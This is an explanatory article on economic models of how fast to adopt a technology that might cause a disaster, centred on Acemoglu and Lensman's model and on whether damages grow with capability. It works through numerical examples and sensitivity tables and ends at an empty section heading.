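# Technology risk: damages that grow with capability and damages of fixed size

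## How fast to adopt a technology that might cause a disaster

Economists treat the adoption of a new technology as a problem of timing. The new technology often starts out no better than the one it competes with, then improves faster and eventually produces more. If it were certain to be harmless, each sector should switch once the new technology produces more there than the old one. The decision is harder when the technology may later turn out to do serious damage, because society loses output by waiting and risks that damage by going ahead.

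*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents the model that most directly addresses this case. Acemoglu and Lensman had artificial intelligence in mind, but little of the mathematics is specific to it. The model economy has many sectors, each using either an old technology with productivity Q_O or a new one with productivity Q_N. Productivity measures capability, or how much a technology can do, and Q_N grows faster than Q_O. At some point, a disaster may reveal that the new technology is harmful. From then on, every sector that still uses it suffers damages year after year. Adoption, X, is the share of sectors using the new technology, and the problem is to choose X over time without knowing whether a disaster will happen.

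How fast to adopt a technology that might cause a disaster depends on how large the damages would be, and in particular on whether they grow with the technology's capability. If damages are proportional to capability and exceed what the technology produces, adoption should be slower when progress is faster, except perhaps in the early years. Faster progress should instead speed up adoption if damages have a fixed size. Acemoglu and Lensman derived the first result in their article and the second in its *Online Appendix* (2024), where they changed only the assumption about damages.

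### The planner and the value of later years

Both results describe what a planner would choose, where a planner is an imagined decision-maker who weighs all of society's gains and losses, including those a private firm would ignore. Suppose a firm can earn $10 million by switching to the new technology, and the switch brings expected damages of $15 million, of which $4 million fall on the firm. The firm would switch because it expects to come out $6 million ahead, but the planner would not, because the full $15 million in damages exceeds the gain. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation on social media as a possible real case, since it could be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for platforms.

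The planner is also risk-neutral, so she considers a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million as bad as losing $1 million for certain. While a planner who disliked risk would hesitate over a dangerous technology for that reason alone, she hesitates only if waiting improves the expected outcome.

She has to compare gains and losses that arrive at different dates, and the comparison depends on two rates. The first is the growth rate, g, at which a technology's productivity rises each year. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the old technology grows at 2% a year, in line with the trend in developed economies, and the new one at either 2.6% or 3.8%. If the two start level, the new technology is about 13% ahead after 20 years in the slower case and 43% ahead in the faster one. A delay in the first year or two therefore sacrifices very little, because the new technology is barely ahead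 by then.

The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which the planner marks down future gains and losses. Acemoglu and Lensman use 4%, to match a risk-free interest rate of 4%. At that rate, $100 due in 20 years counts for about $45 today.

Growth and discounting pull in opposite directions. Take a payment that starts at $1 a year, grows at rate g and continues forever. Each later year's payment is larger by the growth and counts for less by the discounting, so its value today shrinks at the difference between the two rates, ρ − g. Adding up all the years gives a present value of

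1/(ρ − g).

With ρ at 4%, a payment of $1 a year that never grows is worth 1/0.04, or $25. At 2% growth it is worth $50, at 2.6% about $71, and at 3.8% $500. If g reached ρ, every future year would count as much as the first and the sum would be infinite. Acemoglu and Lensman rule this out by assuming that ρ is greater than the new technology's growth rate, g_N. But their faster case is close to that limit, so its value depends heavily on the discount rate. With ρ at 5% instead of 4%, the $500 would drop to $83.

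The same arithmetic applies to losses. A constant yearly loss of $1 has a present value of $25, however fast the technology improves. A yearly loss that starts at $1 and grows with the technology has a present value of $71 in the slower case and $500 in the faster one.

### Hazard and irreversibility

For a catastrophe that could happen at any time, the hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that it happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026) gives an example in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a study of proposals to slow frontier AI development. A hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to a cumulative risk of 0.12, and the probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly below 12% because the hazard rate in later months applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

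In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner doesn't know whether a disaster is coming or when it would arrive. She initially puts the probability that one is coming, μ, at 20%. If one is coming, its hazard rate, λ, is 5% a year, so the average wait is 1/λ, or 20 years. The hazard she faces is therefore the product μλ, which starts at 0.20 × 0.05, or 1% a year.

These inputs are illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman took a median estimate of existential risk of about 10% from a survey of AI experts, then doubled it to 20% to also cover misuse that falls short of an existential threat. They cite no evidence for the 20-year wait. They acknowledge a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the values of the few parameters that matter.

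A disaster would be far less worrying if every sector could immediately stop using the technology. Irreversibility, written η, is the chance that a sector which has adopted the technology cannot go back after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman set it at one half. If 40 sectors out of 100 are using the technology when the disaster strikes, about 20 return to the old one, and the other 20 keep using the new one and suffer damages every year from then on. Their example is the use of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to reverse even if it becomes clear that students are learning less.

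In the model, large damages are a reason to wait only because adoption can be irreversible. If η is zero, every sector can abandon the new technology after a disaster but before damages begin, so the planner expects no loss from one. She would then adopt the technology wherever it produced more than the old one, however large the potential damages. If η is above zero, she gains by holding back until she knows more. Economists call this a precautionary motive, and it applies even to a planner who is indifferent to risk.

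### How a belief in danger falls while nothing goes wrong

In this model, the planner learns from each year that passes without a disaster. She uses Bayes' rule, which shifts belief toward whichever possibility made the evidence more likely. A year without a disaster is certain if none is coming and about 95% likely if one is, so each such year is weak evidence of safety, and this evidence accumulates.

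Suppose there are 1,000 possible worlds, and a disaster will eventually strike in 200 of them. After 20 years, it has struck in about 126 of the 200 and is still to come in the other 74. A planner who has seen no disaster in 20 years must be in one of those 74 worlds or one of the 800 safe ones, so the probability that she is in a dangerous world is 74 out of 874, or about 8%. After 40 years without a disaster, 27 dangerous worlds remain alongside the 800 safe ones, and the probability falls to about 3%.

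The same reasoning over a very short stretch of time gives the formula in the model. In a short time dt, the disaster strikes in a share λ dt of the dangerous worlds, and these drop out of the quiet group. The belief therefore changes at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

At the starting values the right-hand side is −0.05 × 0.20 × 0.80, so the belief falls by 0.8 percentage points a year. By year 20 the fall has slowed to about 0.4 points a year. The factor μ causes this slowdown, because the belief of a planner who already thinks a disaster unlikely can't fall much further. The factor 1 − μ slows the fall when μ is close to 1, because someone almost certain that a disaster is coming will interpret a quiet year as a delay. A small λ also slows learning. If the average wait were 40 years instead of 20, the belief after 20 quiet years would still be about 13%.

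| Quiet years so far | Belief that a disaster is coming (μ) | Yearly hazard the planner faces (μλ) | Yearly hazard of a disaster that leaves a given adopting sector stuck (μλη) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.0% | 0.50% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 0.42% | 0.21% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 0.06% | 0.03% |

Each year, the planner uses the last column to compare each sector's extra output from the new technology with its expected loss from getting stuck. Suppose that switching adds $3 million a year in one sector, and that getting stuck would cost $1 billion in present value. At the start, the expected loss is 0.5% of $1 billion, or $5 million a year, so the sector should wait. After 20 years without a disaster, the expected loss is about $2 million, and the sector should switch. A second sector has the same gain, but getting stuck would cost $3 billion. Its expected loss is still about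 $6 million a year after 20 years and about $2.5 million after 40, so it should switch later. Adoption therefore spreads gradually, starting with the least dangerous sectors.

This example holds the gain and the loss constant so that only the belief changes. In the full model, the gain rises as the new technology improves relative to the old one, and the loss also rises if damages are proportional to capability. The belief falls on the same schedule whatever the level of adoption, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns with time rather than from use. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognize many misuses of a technology before it is widespread.

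### Where the models come from

The question has roots in the economics of pollution. Stokey (1998), in *Are There Limits to Growth?*, modeled pollution that first rises and then falls as income per person grows, and asked whether growth can continue under ever stricter environmental regulation. Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, studied technologies that cost or save lives. As people get richer, the value they place on survival may rise faster than their consumption, so a society may do best to accept slower growth in exchange for safety. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, extended this framework to catastrophes that could end civilization, with a hazard that rises with total consumption and falls with total spending on safety. Acemoglu and Lensman noted that Aschenbrenner's model omits the speed of adoption across sectors and learning about the danger, both of which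 are central to their own model. The abstract of their 2023 working paper, *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, tied slower adoption to proportional damages alone, while the abstract of the version published in 2024 specified damages that are "large and proportional". In the same journal that year, Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, weighed the growth that AI might bring against the possibility of human extinction, and asked when society should continue and when it should stop.

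Later work has questioned two simplifications in these models. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, point out that earlier models let society learn either by waiting, as in Acemoglu and Lensman, or by using the technology, as in a 2025 model by the economist Joshua Gans. They allow for both, and find that a cap on how fast a technology may scale up, revised as information arrives, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that much of the literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. If some risky technology already exists, stagnation carries its own risk, and further progress may shorten the exposure to it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology is safe, so in their model a sector that waits loses only output.

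## What it means for damage to grow with capability

People who warn that a technology's risk grows as it improves may mean that severity, probability or exposure grows. Severity is how much harm a disaster does wherever the technology is in use, probability is how likely the disaster is, and exposure is how much of the economy uses the technology when the disaster happens. Expected harm is roughly the product of the three, so it rises eightfold if each doubles.

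The managers of a pesticide plant with a 20-tonne tank of poison gas could double its output in three ways. They could install a faster reactor and refill the same tank twice as often. The worst possible leak would still release 20 tonnes, so severity would not change, although the extra deliveries might make a leak more likely. They could instead install a tank twice the size, and the worst leak would then release 40 tonnes. Or they could build a copy of the plant beside another town. That would double exposure, so if the design had a hidden flaw, two towns would suffer instead of one. Of the three options, only the larger tank would make an accident at the original plant more severe.

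### Severity, probability and exposure in the models

In the main model of Acemoglu and Lensman, a sector that still uses the new technology after a disaster suffers damages of δ_i Q_N a year, where δ_i is the harm per unit of capability in sector i. Adding up all the sectors gives total yearly damages:

D = (∫δ_i x_i di) Q_N.

Here x_i is 1 if sector i uses the new technology and 0 otherwise, and the integral sums over all sectors. The bracketed term combines exposure with how dangerous the technology is in each sector that uses it. Multiplying by Q_N makes the total proportional to capability.

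Suppose the economy has four sectors of equal size, with δ_i equal to 1, 2, 3 and 4, and capability starts at 1. If only the two safest sectors use the technology, total damages are (1 + 2)/4, or 0.75. Doubling capability raises them to 1.5. Doubling adoption instead, so that all four sectors use the technology, raises them further, to 2.5, because the two new sectors are more dangerous than the first two.

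D does not include the probability of a disaster. The hazard, μλ, depends on neither capability nor adoption, and it falls during quiet years, so severity and probability can move in opposite directions. If capability grows at 3.8% a year, it slightly more than doubles over 20 quiet years, and so does the severity of a disaster in any given sector. The hazard falls by 58% over the same period, which leaves expected damages at a given level of adoption about 10% lower than at the start.

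In Gan's model, capability instead raises the probability of a catastrophe. The hazard added by each unit of capability grows ninefold over the course of development, so three quarters of the cumulative risk at full speed comes from the second half of the capability gained. Koh and Sanguanmoo use a single variable, the technology's level, to represent either its deployment or its development, and if the technology is dangerous, harm rises with that level. One variable is enough to study how to limit the speed of scaling up, as they do, but not to tell a better technology in the same number of sectors from the same technology in more sectors.

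Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, separates severity, probability and exposure in a model of one firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Wider deployment makes a security breach both more likely and more damaging, security spending makes it less likely, and greater capability makes it more damaging. Suppose capability quadruples while deployment stays the same. The damage from a breach also quadruples. If the firm was already spending on security, its best response is to spend enough more to halve the probability of a breach, so its expected loss from breaches only doubles. Someone who observed only the expected loss would underestimate how fast severity was rising.

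EU legislators drew part of this distinction in the AI Act. *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and *Recital 110* states that the systemic risks of general-purpose AI models "increase with model capabilities and model reach". Reach is a form of exposure. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study in a European Commission collection, measures it by the number of people who interact directly with a model. The study gives bias as an example of a harm that can become systemic through wide use, even if the model is far from the technological frontier. Recital 110 does not specify whether capability makes harm more severe or more probable, or how fast risk increases.

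### Damages as a power of capability

To say how fast severity grows, we need a relationship between damages and capability. Acemoglu and Lensman work out only the proportional and fixed cases. The following formula is not part of their model, but it puts both on one scale:

yearly damages in a sector = c × Q_N^θ.

If capability starts at 1, the constant c is the damage a disaster would cause at the start. The exponent θ determines how damages grow. Doubling capability multiplies damages by 2^θ, so they are fixed when θ = 0 and double when θ = 1, in proportion to capability. When θ is between 0 and 1, damages grow more slowly than capability, and when θ is above 1 they grow faster.

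At the pesticide plant, capability is output and damages are the harm from the worst leak. If the plant doubles its output but keeps the same tank, the exponent is 0. If it doubles the tank too, the exponent is 1, provided harm is proportional to the gas released. If the larger cloud also reached a crowded district and did three times the harm, the exponent would be about 1.6.

Choi uses the same kind of formula for the damage from a security breach, with an exponent of 1 as the standard case and 0 for damage that does not depend on capability. The exponent in Choi's model reflects how firms manage AI. More capable systems cause more damage because firms give them wider access to data and more authority to act, and a firm can lower the exponent by limiting each system to what its task requires. The pesticide plant's managers can similarly double output without doubling the size of the tank.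 An exponent may therefore reflect an industry's current practice more than the technology itself.

### The cost of a sector that cannot go back

The exponent matters most for a sector that is stuck with the technology, because its damages continue every year. Take such a sector with damages of 1 in the first year after a disaster, and a discount rate ρ of 4%. If capability grows at rate g_N, damages grow at θg_N, so their present value is

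1/(ρ − θg_N),

provided that θg_N is less than ρ.

| Exponent θ | Damages when capability doubles | Present value if capability grows at 2.6% | Present value if capability grows at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed) | Unchanged | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as large | 37 | 48 |
| 1 (proportional) | Twice as large | 71 | 500 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as large | 1,000 | Infinite |
| 2 | 4 times as large | Infinite | Infinite |

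If damages grow with capability raised to the power 0.5, faster progress increases the loss from being stuck by only about 30%, compared with a sevenfold increase if damages are proportional to capability. Damages can therefore grow with capability without being very sensitive to the pace of progress.

Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that ρ is greater than g_N guarantees a finite sum only for exponents up to 1. At 3.8% growth, the sum is infinite with an exponent of 1.06. A planner who took this infinite sum literally would never adopt the technology in any sector that might get stuck, because even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite gain.

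Even the finite figure of 500 depends on the distant future. Only about 91 of it comes from the first century after the disaster. Half comes from losses more than 346 years after the disaster, by which time yearly damages would be over 500,000 times their initial size. Few real harms could grow that much before they had destroyed everything.

### Damages with a ceiling

A leak from the pesticide plant can harm only the people within its reach, so once the tank is large enough to poison the whole town, a larger one adds no victims. Damages of this kind grow with capability until they reach a maximum. Neither version of Acemoglu and Lensman's model includes them.

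Suppose that damages are proportional to capability until they reach ten times their initial size. They reach this ceiling after 89 years if capability grows at 2.6% a year, and after 61 years if it grows at 3.8%. The present value of the damages is then 58 in the slower case and 79 in the faster one, compared with 71 and 500 without a ceiling. With the ceiling, faster progress raises the present value of the damages from being stuck by about a third, instead of multiplying it by seven. If damages can only double, the present values are 39 and 42, so the pace of progress hardly matters.

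A ceiling also makes the infinite sums finite. With an exponent of 2 and a tenfold ceiling, the present values are about 101 and 129. The height of the ceiling may therefore matter more than the exact exponent for a technology whose damages might grow faster than its capability.

Climate economists have found the same sensitivity to the form of damages. In *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, Weitzman (2011) compared two ways to model the harm from warming. In the usual one, a given amount of warming takes a fixed share of consumption. In the other, it takes a fixed amount of welfare, which people would give up a larger share of their consumption to avoid as they get richer. Weitzman set both so that 2°C of warming would cost 2% of consumption at today's level, and assumed that consumption grows at 2% a year. To avoid 4°C of warming in 150 years, people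 today would be willing to pay 0.4% of their consumption under the usual form and 7.5% under the other. While the fixed welfare loss is small, its equivalent in goods grows roughly with the square of consumption in this example, so Weitzman was in effect comparing exponents of about 1 and 2.

Tol (2019), in *A social cost of carbon for (almost) every country*, varied a related assumption about how quickly countries become less vulnerable to warming as their incomes rise. The estimated harm from an extra tonne of carbon was about $6 when this effect was about half as strong as Tol's central estimate, and $445 when it was about one and a half times as strong. Raising the yearly discount rate on future welfare from 0.1% to 5% only lowered the estimate from about $30 to $12. The parallel with technology is loose, because part of Tol's result comes from differences between rich and poor countries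 today. But Tol concluded that the link between income and damages mattered more than the discount rate, and that few researchers had tried to estimate it.

### Benefits grow as well

A stuck sector also keeps producing with the new technology. Its output is α_i Q_N a year, where α_i measures how well the technology suits the sector, so growth and discounting multiply the benefits just as they multiply proportional damages. The present value of output minus damages is

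(α_i − δ_i) Q_N/(ρ − g_N).

The sign depends only on whether δ_i is larger than α_i, which is what distinguishes large damages from small ones. The growth rate then magnifies the resulting loss or gain. The table below shows this for a stuck sector whose output starts at 1 a year.

| Damages in the first year | How damages grow | Output minus damages, capability growing at 2.6% | Output minus damages, capability growing at 3.8% |
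|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Proportional | −143 | −1,000 |
| 3 | Fixed | −4 | +425 |
| 0.5 | Proportional | +36 | +250 |
| 0.5 | Fixed | +59 | +488 |

With large proportional damages, faster progress turns a loss of 143 into a loss of 1,000. If damages start at the same level but stay fixed, faster progress turns a small loss into a large gain, because output soon outgrows them. Faster progress also produces a larger gain when damages are proportional but small. It therefore makes the stuck sector worse off only if damages both grow with capability and exceed what the technology produces.

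A stuck sector also gives up the output of the old technology, which has a present value of 50 if it starts at 1 and grows at 2%. The total loss from getting stuck with large proportional damages is therefore 193 in the slower case and 1,050 in the faster one. The planner waits longer when progress is faster because this loss is larger.

The ratio of damages to output stays constant only if damages are proportional to output. If damages grow with an exponent below 1, the ratio falls as the technology improves, so large damages eventually become small relative to output. The same happens if damages have a ceiling, though it can take a long time. If damages start at three times output and stop growing at ten times their initial size, output overtakes them after about 131 years in the slower case and 90 in the faster one.

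With an exponent above 1, the ratio of damages to output rises as capability grows, so small damages can become large. If damages start at half of output and the exponent is 1.5, they equal output once capability has quadrupled, which takes about 53 years at 2.6% annual growth and 36 years at 3.8%. A sector that was worth keeping on the new technology just after a disaster could later become a net loss and be unable to switch back.

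## Proportional damages: faster progress, slower adoption

When damages grow with capability and exceed output, faster progress makes being stuck with a technology more harmful. But it also makes the technology more productive as long as nothing goes wrong. To see which effect is stronger, Acemoglu and Lensman work out whether the planner should use the new technology in each sector at each date.

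The planner maximizes the expected present value of output minus damages. Until a disaster strikes, any sector can switch between the two technologies at no cost. The new technology improves, and society learns, at the same rate however many sectors use it. Adopting the technology this year therefore affects the next year's choices only if a disaster strikes this year. The planner can treat each sector and each year separately, and weigh the year's extra output against the year's risk of getting stuck.

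### The cost of getting stuck

The derivation starts with what happens after a disaster. A sector that is free to choose can produce Q_O a year with the old technology, or (α_i − δ_i)Q_N a year with the new one, after subtracting damages. Acemoglu and Lensman assume large damages in every sector:

α_i ≤ δ_i.

The new technology then yields nothing or less than nothing after a disaster, so every sector that can go back does so for good. Its future output has a present value of Q_O/(ρ − g_O). The cost of getting stuck is that amount minus the present value of a stuck sector's output after damages:

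Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α_i − δ_i)Q_N/(ρ − g_N).

With large damages the stuck sector's value is zero or negative, so subtracting it can only add to the cost.

### The condition for adopting

Before a disaster, the planner should use the new technology in sector i if

α_i Q_N − Q_O > μλη_i [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α_i − δ_i)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

This is equation 7 in the article. The left side is the extra output from using the new technology for a year. The right side multiplies the cost of getting stuck by μλη_i, the yearly hazard of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck.

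In a sector where α is 1 and damages are three times output, the planner faces the following choice 40 years after the two technologies started at the same level. The figures use the parameters of Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example and count the old technology's output in that year as 1.

| | New technology growing at 2.6% | New technology growing at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Output with the new technology | 1.27 | 2.05 |
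| Extra output from using it | 0.27 | 1.05 |
| Cost of getting stuck | 232 | 2,104 |
| Yearly hazard of getting stuck | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Expected loss per year | 0.19 | 1.72 |
| Best choice | Adopt | Wait |

The faster technology offers about four times the gain, but the loss from getting stuck with it is about nine times as large. The sector should therefore adopt the slower technology and wait to adopt the faster one, even though a disaster is equally likely with either.

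### The damage threshold

To find total adoption, Acemoglu and Lensman let sectors differ only in how dangerous the technology is there, so that α and η are the same everywhere. There is then a threshold, L, such that the planner adopts the technology in every sector with δ_i below L and in no other. They write q for the logarithm of Q_N/Q_O, which they call the quality gap, so Q_O/Q_N equals e^(−q). Setting the two sides of equation 7 equal, putting L in place of δ_i and dividing by μλη and Q_N gives their equation 8:

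(L − α)/(ρ − g_N) = (α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − g_O).

The first term on the right is the extra output divided by the hazard. It is the highest cost of getting stuck that the extra output would justify. Part of that cost is the lost output of the old technology, which the second term subtracts. What remains is the largest net loss from the new technology that the planner should risk, as a present value. Multiplying it by ρ − g_N converts it into a yearly loss:

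L = α + (ρ − g_N)[(α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − g_O)].

In year 40 of the slower case, the two terms in the square brackets are 261 and 39, and their difference is about 221. Multiplying this by 1.4% gives 3.1, so L is 4.1. In the faster case, the terms are 627 and 24, and their difference is 603. The planner could justify a much larger present value of losses, but at 3.8% growth even a small yearly loss has a huge present value. Multiplying 603 by 0.2% gives 1.2, so L is only 2.2.

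Proposition 1 in the article gives the adoption threshold, L. For a given belief μ and quality gap q, L rises with α and falls with g_O, the old technology's growth rate, because a stuck sector gives up more when the old technology grows faster. L also rises with q and falls with μ and λ. It falls with g_N as long as L is above α, which is true once any sector has adopted, because damages are at least α in every sector.

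### Why adoption is gradual and later speeds up

At the start of the numerical example, L is below the damages of even the safest sector, so no sector should adopt the new technology. L then rises as a disaster comes to seem less likely and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. Adoption begins after about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one, and spreads from the safest sectors to the most dangerous.

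The planner waits because a disaster is still too likely to justify exposing the sector to it. She is not waiting in order to learn, since in this model the information arrives whatever she does. If she could learn nothing and the belief stayed at 20%, the same condition would still keep the dangerous sectors on the old technology, and for much longer.

One might expect adoption to slow down over time, since the belief falls by less and less each year. But L depends on 1/μ, and this grows almost exponentially. With an initial belief of 20% and λ at 5%,

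1/μ = 1 + 4e^(0.05t),

which is 5 at the start, 12 after 20 years, 31 after 40 and 81 after 60. Each time the belief halves, the same extra output justifies twice the cost of getting stuck. A drop from 2% to 1% therefore does as much for adoption as a drop from 20% to 10%.

Proposition 3 describes how fast L rises. The rise is slower if the old technology grows faster or, once the quality gap is large enough, if the new technology grows faster. As long as the new technology is ahead, the rise accelerates whenever the new technology's growth advantage, g_N − g_O, is below a bound that increases over time without limit. The rise must therefore accelerate eventually, if some sectors are still waiting by then. Acemoglu and Lensman printed the inequality for g_N − g_O the wrong way round in the 2023 working paper and corrected it for publication.

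The acceleration depends on the technology being more dangerous in some sectors than in others. In their online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman instead give every sector the same damages and let sectors differ in how much they gain from the technology. When both technologies grow at the same rate and the belief is already low, adoption in this version slows over time.

### Two reasons for slower adoption

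Acemoglu and Lensman argue that faster growth should slow adoption, partly because damages grow faster too, so being unable to stop using the technology does more harm.

The second is that delay gives up a smaller share of the new technology's value. In the slower case, where the effective discount rate ρ − g_N is 1.4%, losing the first ten years of the technology's output reduces its present value by 13%. In the faster case the rate is 0.2%, and the same delay reduces it by only 2%. Most of the benefit then lies so far in the future that the planner can wait for a safer moment and still receive nearly all of it.

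The second reason does not add a separate term to equation 7. A year's delay loses α_i Q_N − Q_O, however fast the technology grows afterwards. Future growth enters only through the loss from getting stuck, where it reduces ρ − g_N in the denominator. The planner wants to wait because faster growth raises that loss, and the small loss from delay makes waiting acceptable even when she expects enormous benefits.

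### The numerical example

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate these results by plotting optimal adoption over 60 years for two growth rates. They take the new technology's growth advantage from McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023), which forecasts how much generative AI and other automation could add to yearly productivity growth. They cite a range of 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points for the United States, and use 0.6 and 1.8. They get the initial belief by doubling the 10% risk from Grace's survey of machine-learning researchers, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). They assume the remaining values.

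| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate, ρ | 4% | Risk-free interest rate of 4% |
| Growth of the old technology, g_O | 2% | Trend GDP growth in developed economies |
| Growth of the new technology, g_N | 2.6% or 3.8% | g_O plus 0.6 or 1.8 points, from McKinsey |
| Initial quality gap, q(0) | 0 | Assumption |
| Productivity of the new technology in each sector, α | 1 | Assumption |
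| Damages per unit of capability, δ_i | Spread evenly from 1 to 5 | Assumption |
| Chance of getting stuck, η | 0.5 | Assumption |
| Hazard rate if a disaster is coming, λ | 5% a year | Assumption |
| Initial belief that a disaster is coming, μ(0) | 20% | Twice the 10% in Grace's survey |

They report that full adoption takes about 40 years at 2.6% growth and almost 60 at 3.8%. Equation 8 gives 43 and 59 years, and these shares of sectors before full adoption.

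| Year | Adoption at 2.6% growth | Adoption at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The faster-improving technology is more widely adopted at first, because it becomes clearly better than the old one sooner, which makes the risk worth taking in the safest sectors. The adoption curves cross shortly before year 22, at about 7% for both. By year 40, the slower-improving technology is used in more than twice as many sectors as the faster one.

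The inputs from outside sources fit the model loosely. McKinsey forecasts productivity growth across the whole economy, which depends on how quickly firms adopt the technology. The model requires the rate at which the technology improves in a sector that already uses it, and that rate could be considerably higher. In Grace's survey, the median answer was 10% for the chance that humans fail to control AI and this causes extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median was 5% both for such an outcome from AI in general and for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. Starting from a belief of 10% instead of 20% would bring full adoption forward to 32 years in the slower case and 46 in the faster one, so the faster technology would still take longer.

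### How fast is fast enough?

Proposition 1 compares growth rates at the same quality gap. Over time, though, faster growth of the new technology also widens the gap, which favors adoption. Proposition 2 combines the two effects. Faster growth of the old technology lowers adoption at every date. Faster growth of the new technology lowers adoption after a certain date, which comes earlier the higher g_N already is. Adoption at any date falls to zero as g_N approaches ρ.

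The date comes from a condition in the proof. If the technologies start level, a slightly higher g_N still raises L in year t as long as

[1 + (ρ − g_N)t] × [1 + μλη/(ρ − g_O)] × e^(−(g_N − g_O)t) ≥ α.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that the wider quality gap can dominate only over short horizons. It dominates for about 10 years in their faster case, but the same condition gives about 251 years in their slower case. Adoption is complete long before 251 years have passed, so a planner who learned that the technology would grow slightly faster than 2.6% should never slow adoption in response. The next table extends the example to other growth rates.

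| Growth of the new technology | Adoption in year 40 | Years until full adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 22% | 55 |
| 2.6% | 78% | 43 |
| 3.0% | 92% | 41 |
| 3.4% | 74% | 44 |
| 3.8% | 30% | 59 |
| 3.9% | 16% | 70 |

Faster growth in the new technology brings full adoption forward up to a growth rate of about 3%, because a technology that is barely better than the old one isn't worth much risk. Beyond that rate, faster growth delays full adoption. The turning point is close to the midpoint between the old technology's growth rate of 2% and the discount rate of 4%. Below the midpoint, the benefit of a wider quality gap outlasts the adoption period, but above it, the growing damage from getting stuck with the new technology soon outweighs that benefit.

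The claim that faster progress slows adoption therefore applies to technologies whose growth rate is already fairly close to the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman plotted two growth rates, one on each side of the turning point, so their figure shows the effect of a large jump in growth but not of a small increase from 2.6%.

### Is the fall to zero an artifact?

The last part of Proposition 2 is the most extreme. In the example, adoption in year 40 is 30% at 3.8% growth, 16% at 3.9% and under 2% at 3.99%. This happens because the bracketed expression in the formula for L stays finite as ρ − g_N approaches zero. L therefore falls to α, and no sector has damages below α.

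Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that this might look paradoxical but argue that it makes sense. If g_N is almost equal to ρ, the technology's benefits are nearly infinite in present value, and a short delay takes away almost none of them. Getting stuck with the technology would bring a nearly infinite loss, so avoiding that matters more. The conclusion follows from the premises, but these include a sector that stays stuck with the technology forever and a yearly loss that grows forever at almost the discount rate.

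Relaxing either premise, or raising the discount rate, changes the time to full adoption as well as the limit. The table shows this time under equation 8 when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption changed | Years to full adoption at 2.6% growth | Years to full adoption at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 59 |
| Discount rate of 5% instead of 4% | 36 | 32 |
| Stuck sectors escape at a rate of 2% a year | 31 | 24 |
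| Planner counts only the first 100 years after a disaster | 39 | 33 |

Each change reverses the order, so the faster technology reaches full adoption first. Under the second change, if stuck sectors escape at a rate of 2% a year, they remain stuck for 50 years on average. The planner then discounts the losses at 6% instead of 4%, because each later year's loss is further away and less likely to occur. Both denominators in equation 8 increase by two percentage points, and the cost of getting stuck no longer grows without limit as g_N approaches 4%. Even if the technology grew at exactly 4%, full adoption would take about 24 years.

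With a limited horizon, adoption also no longer falls to zero. With a discount rate of 5%, it still does, but as growth approaches 5% instead of 4%. At 4.8% growth, full adoption would again take about 55 years.

The fall to zero thus occurs only because losses are permanent and never stop growing. The direct effect in Proposition 1 holds in all three variations. A higher g_N still lowers L for a given belief and quality gap, because it raises the losses from getting stuck. Whether this slows adoption overall depends on how long sectors stay stuck and how much weight the planner gives to losses a century or more away. Acemoglu and Lensman offer a reason to expect some technologies to be hard to reverse, but no evidence that they would stay in place for centuries.

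### Growth below the discount rate

The assumption that ρ is greater than g_N excludes much of what people mean by transformative growth. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a range of growth increases that reaches 3.6 percentage points above the old technology's 2%. The resulting 5.6% growth rate exceeds their 4% discount rate, so equation 8 has no meaningful solution there. Other economists have studied far faster growth. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys models in which extensive automation changes the growth regime, including work on the demanding conditions under which automated AI research would produce explosive growth.

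*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites a forecast at the other extreme, Acemoglu's April 2024 estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) by at most about 0.55% over ten years. The slower case in the numerical example gives the new technology a larger advantage than that in a single year, though Acemoglu's figure covers the whole economy and the example's covers only the sectors that use the technology. In October 2026, Acemoglu said that AI agents had arrived faster than expected but that adoption in production remained slow.

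With a discount rate of 4%, the proportional result applies to growth rates between about 3% and 4%. Below that range, faster growth speeds up adoption, and above it the present values are infinite. A higher discount rate would move the range upward, but a planner who used one would care less about the distant losses that produce the result.

### Damages above output, and indifference to risk

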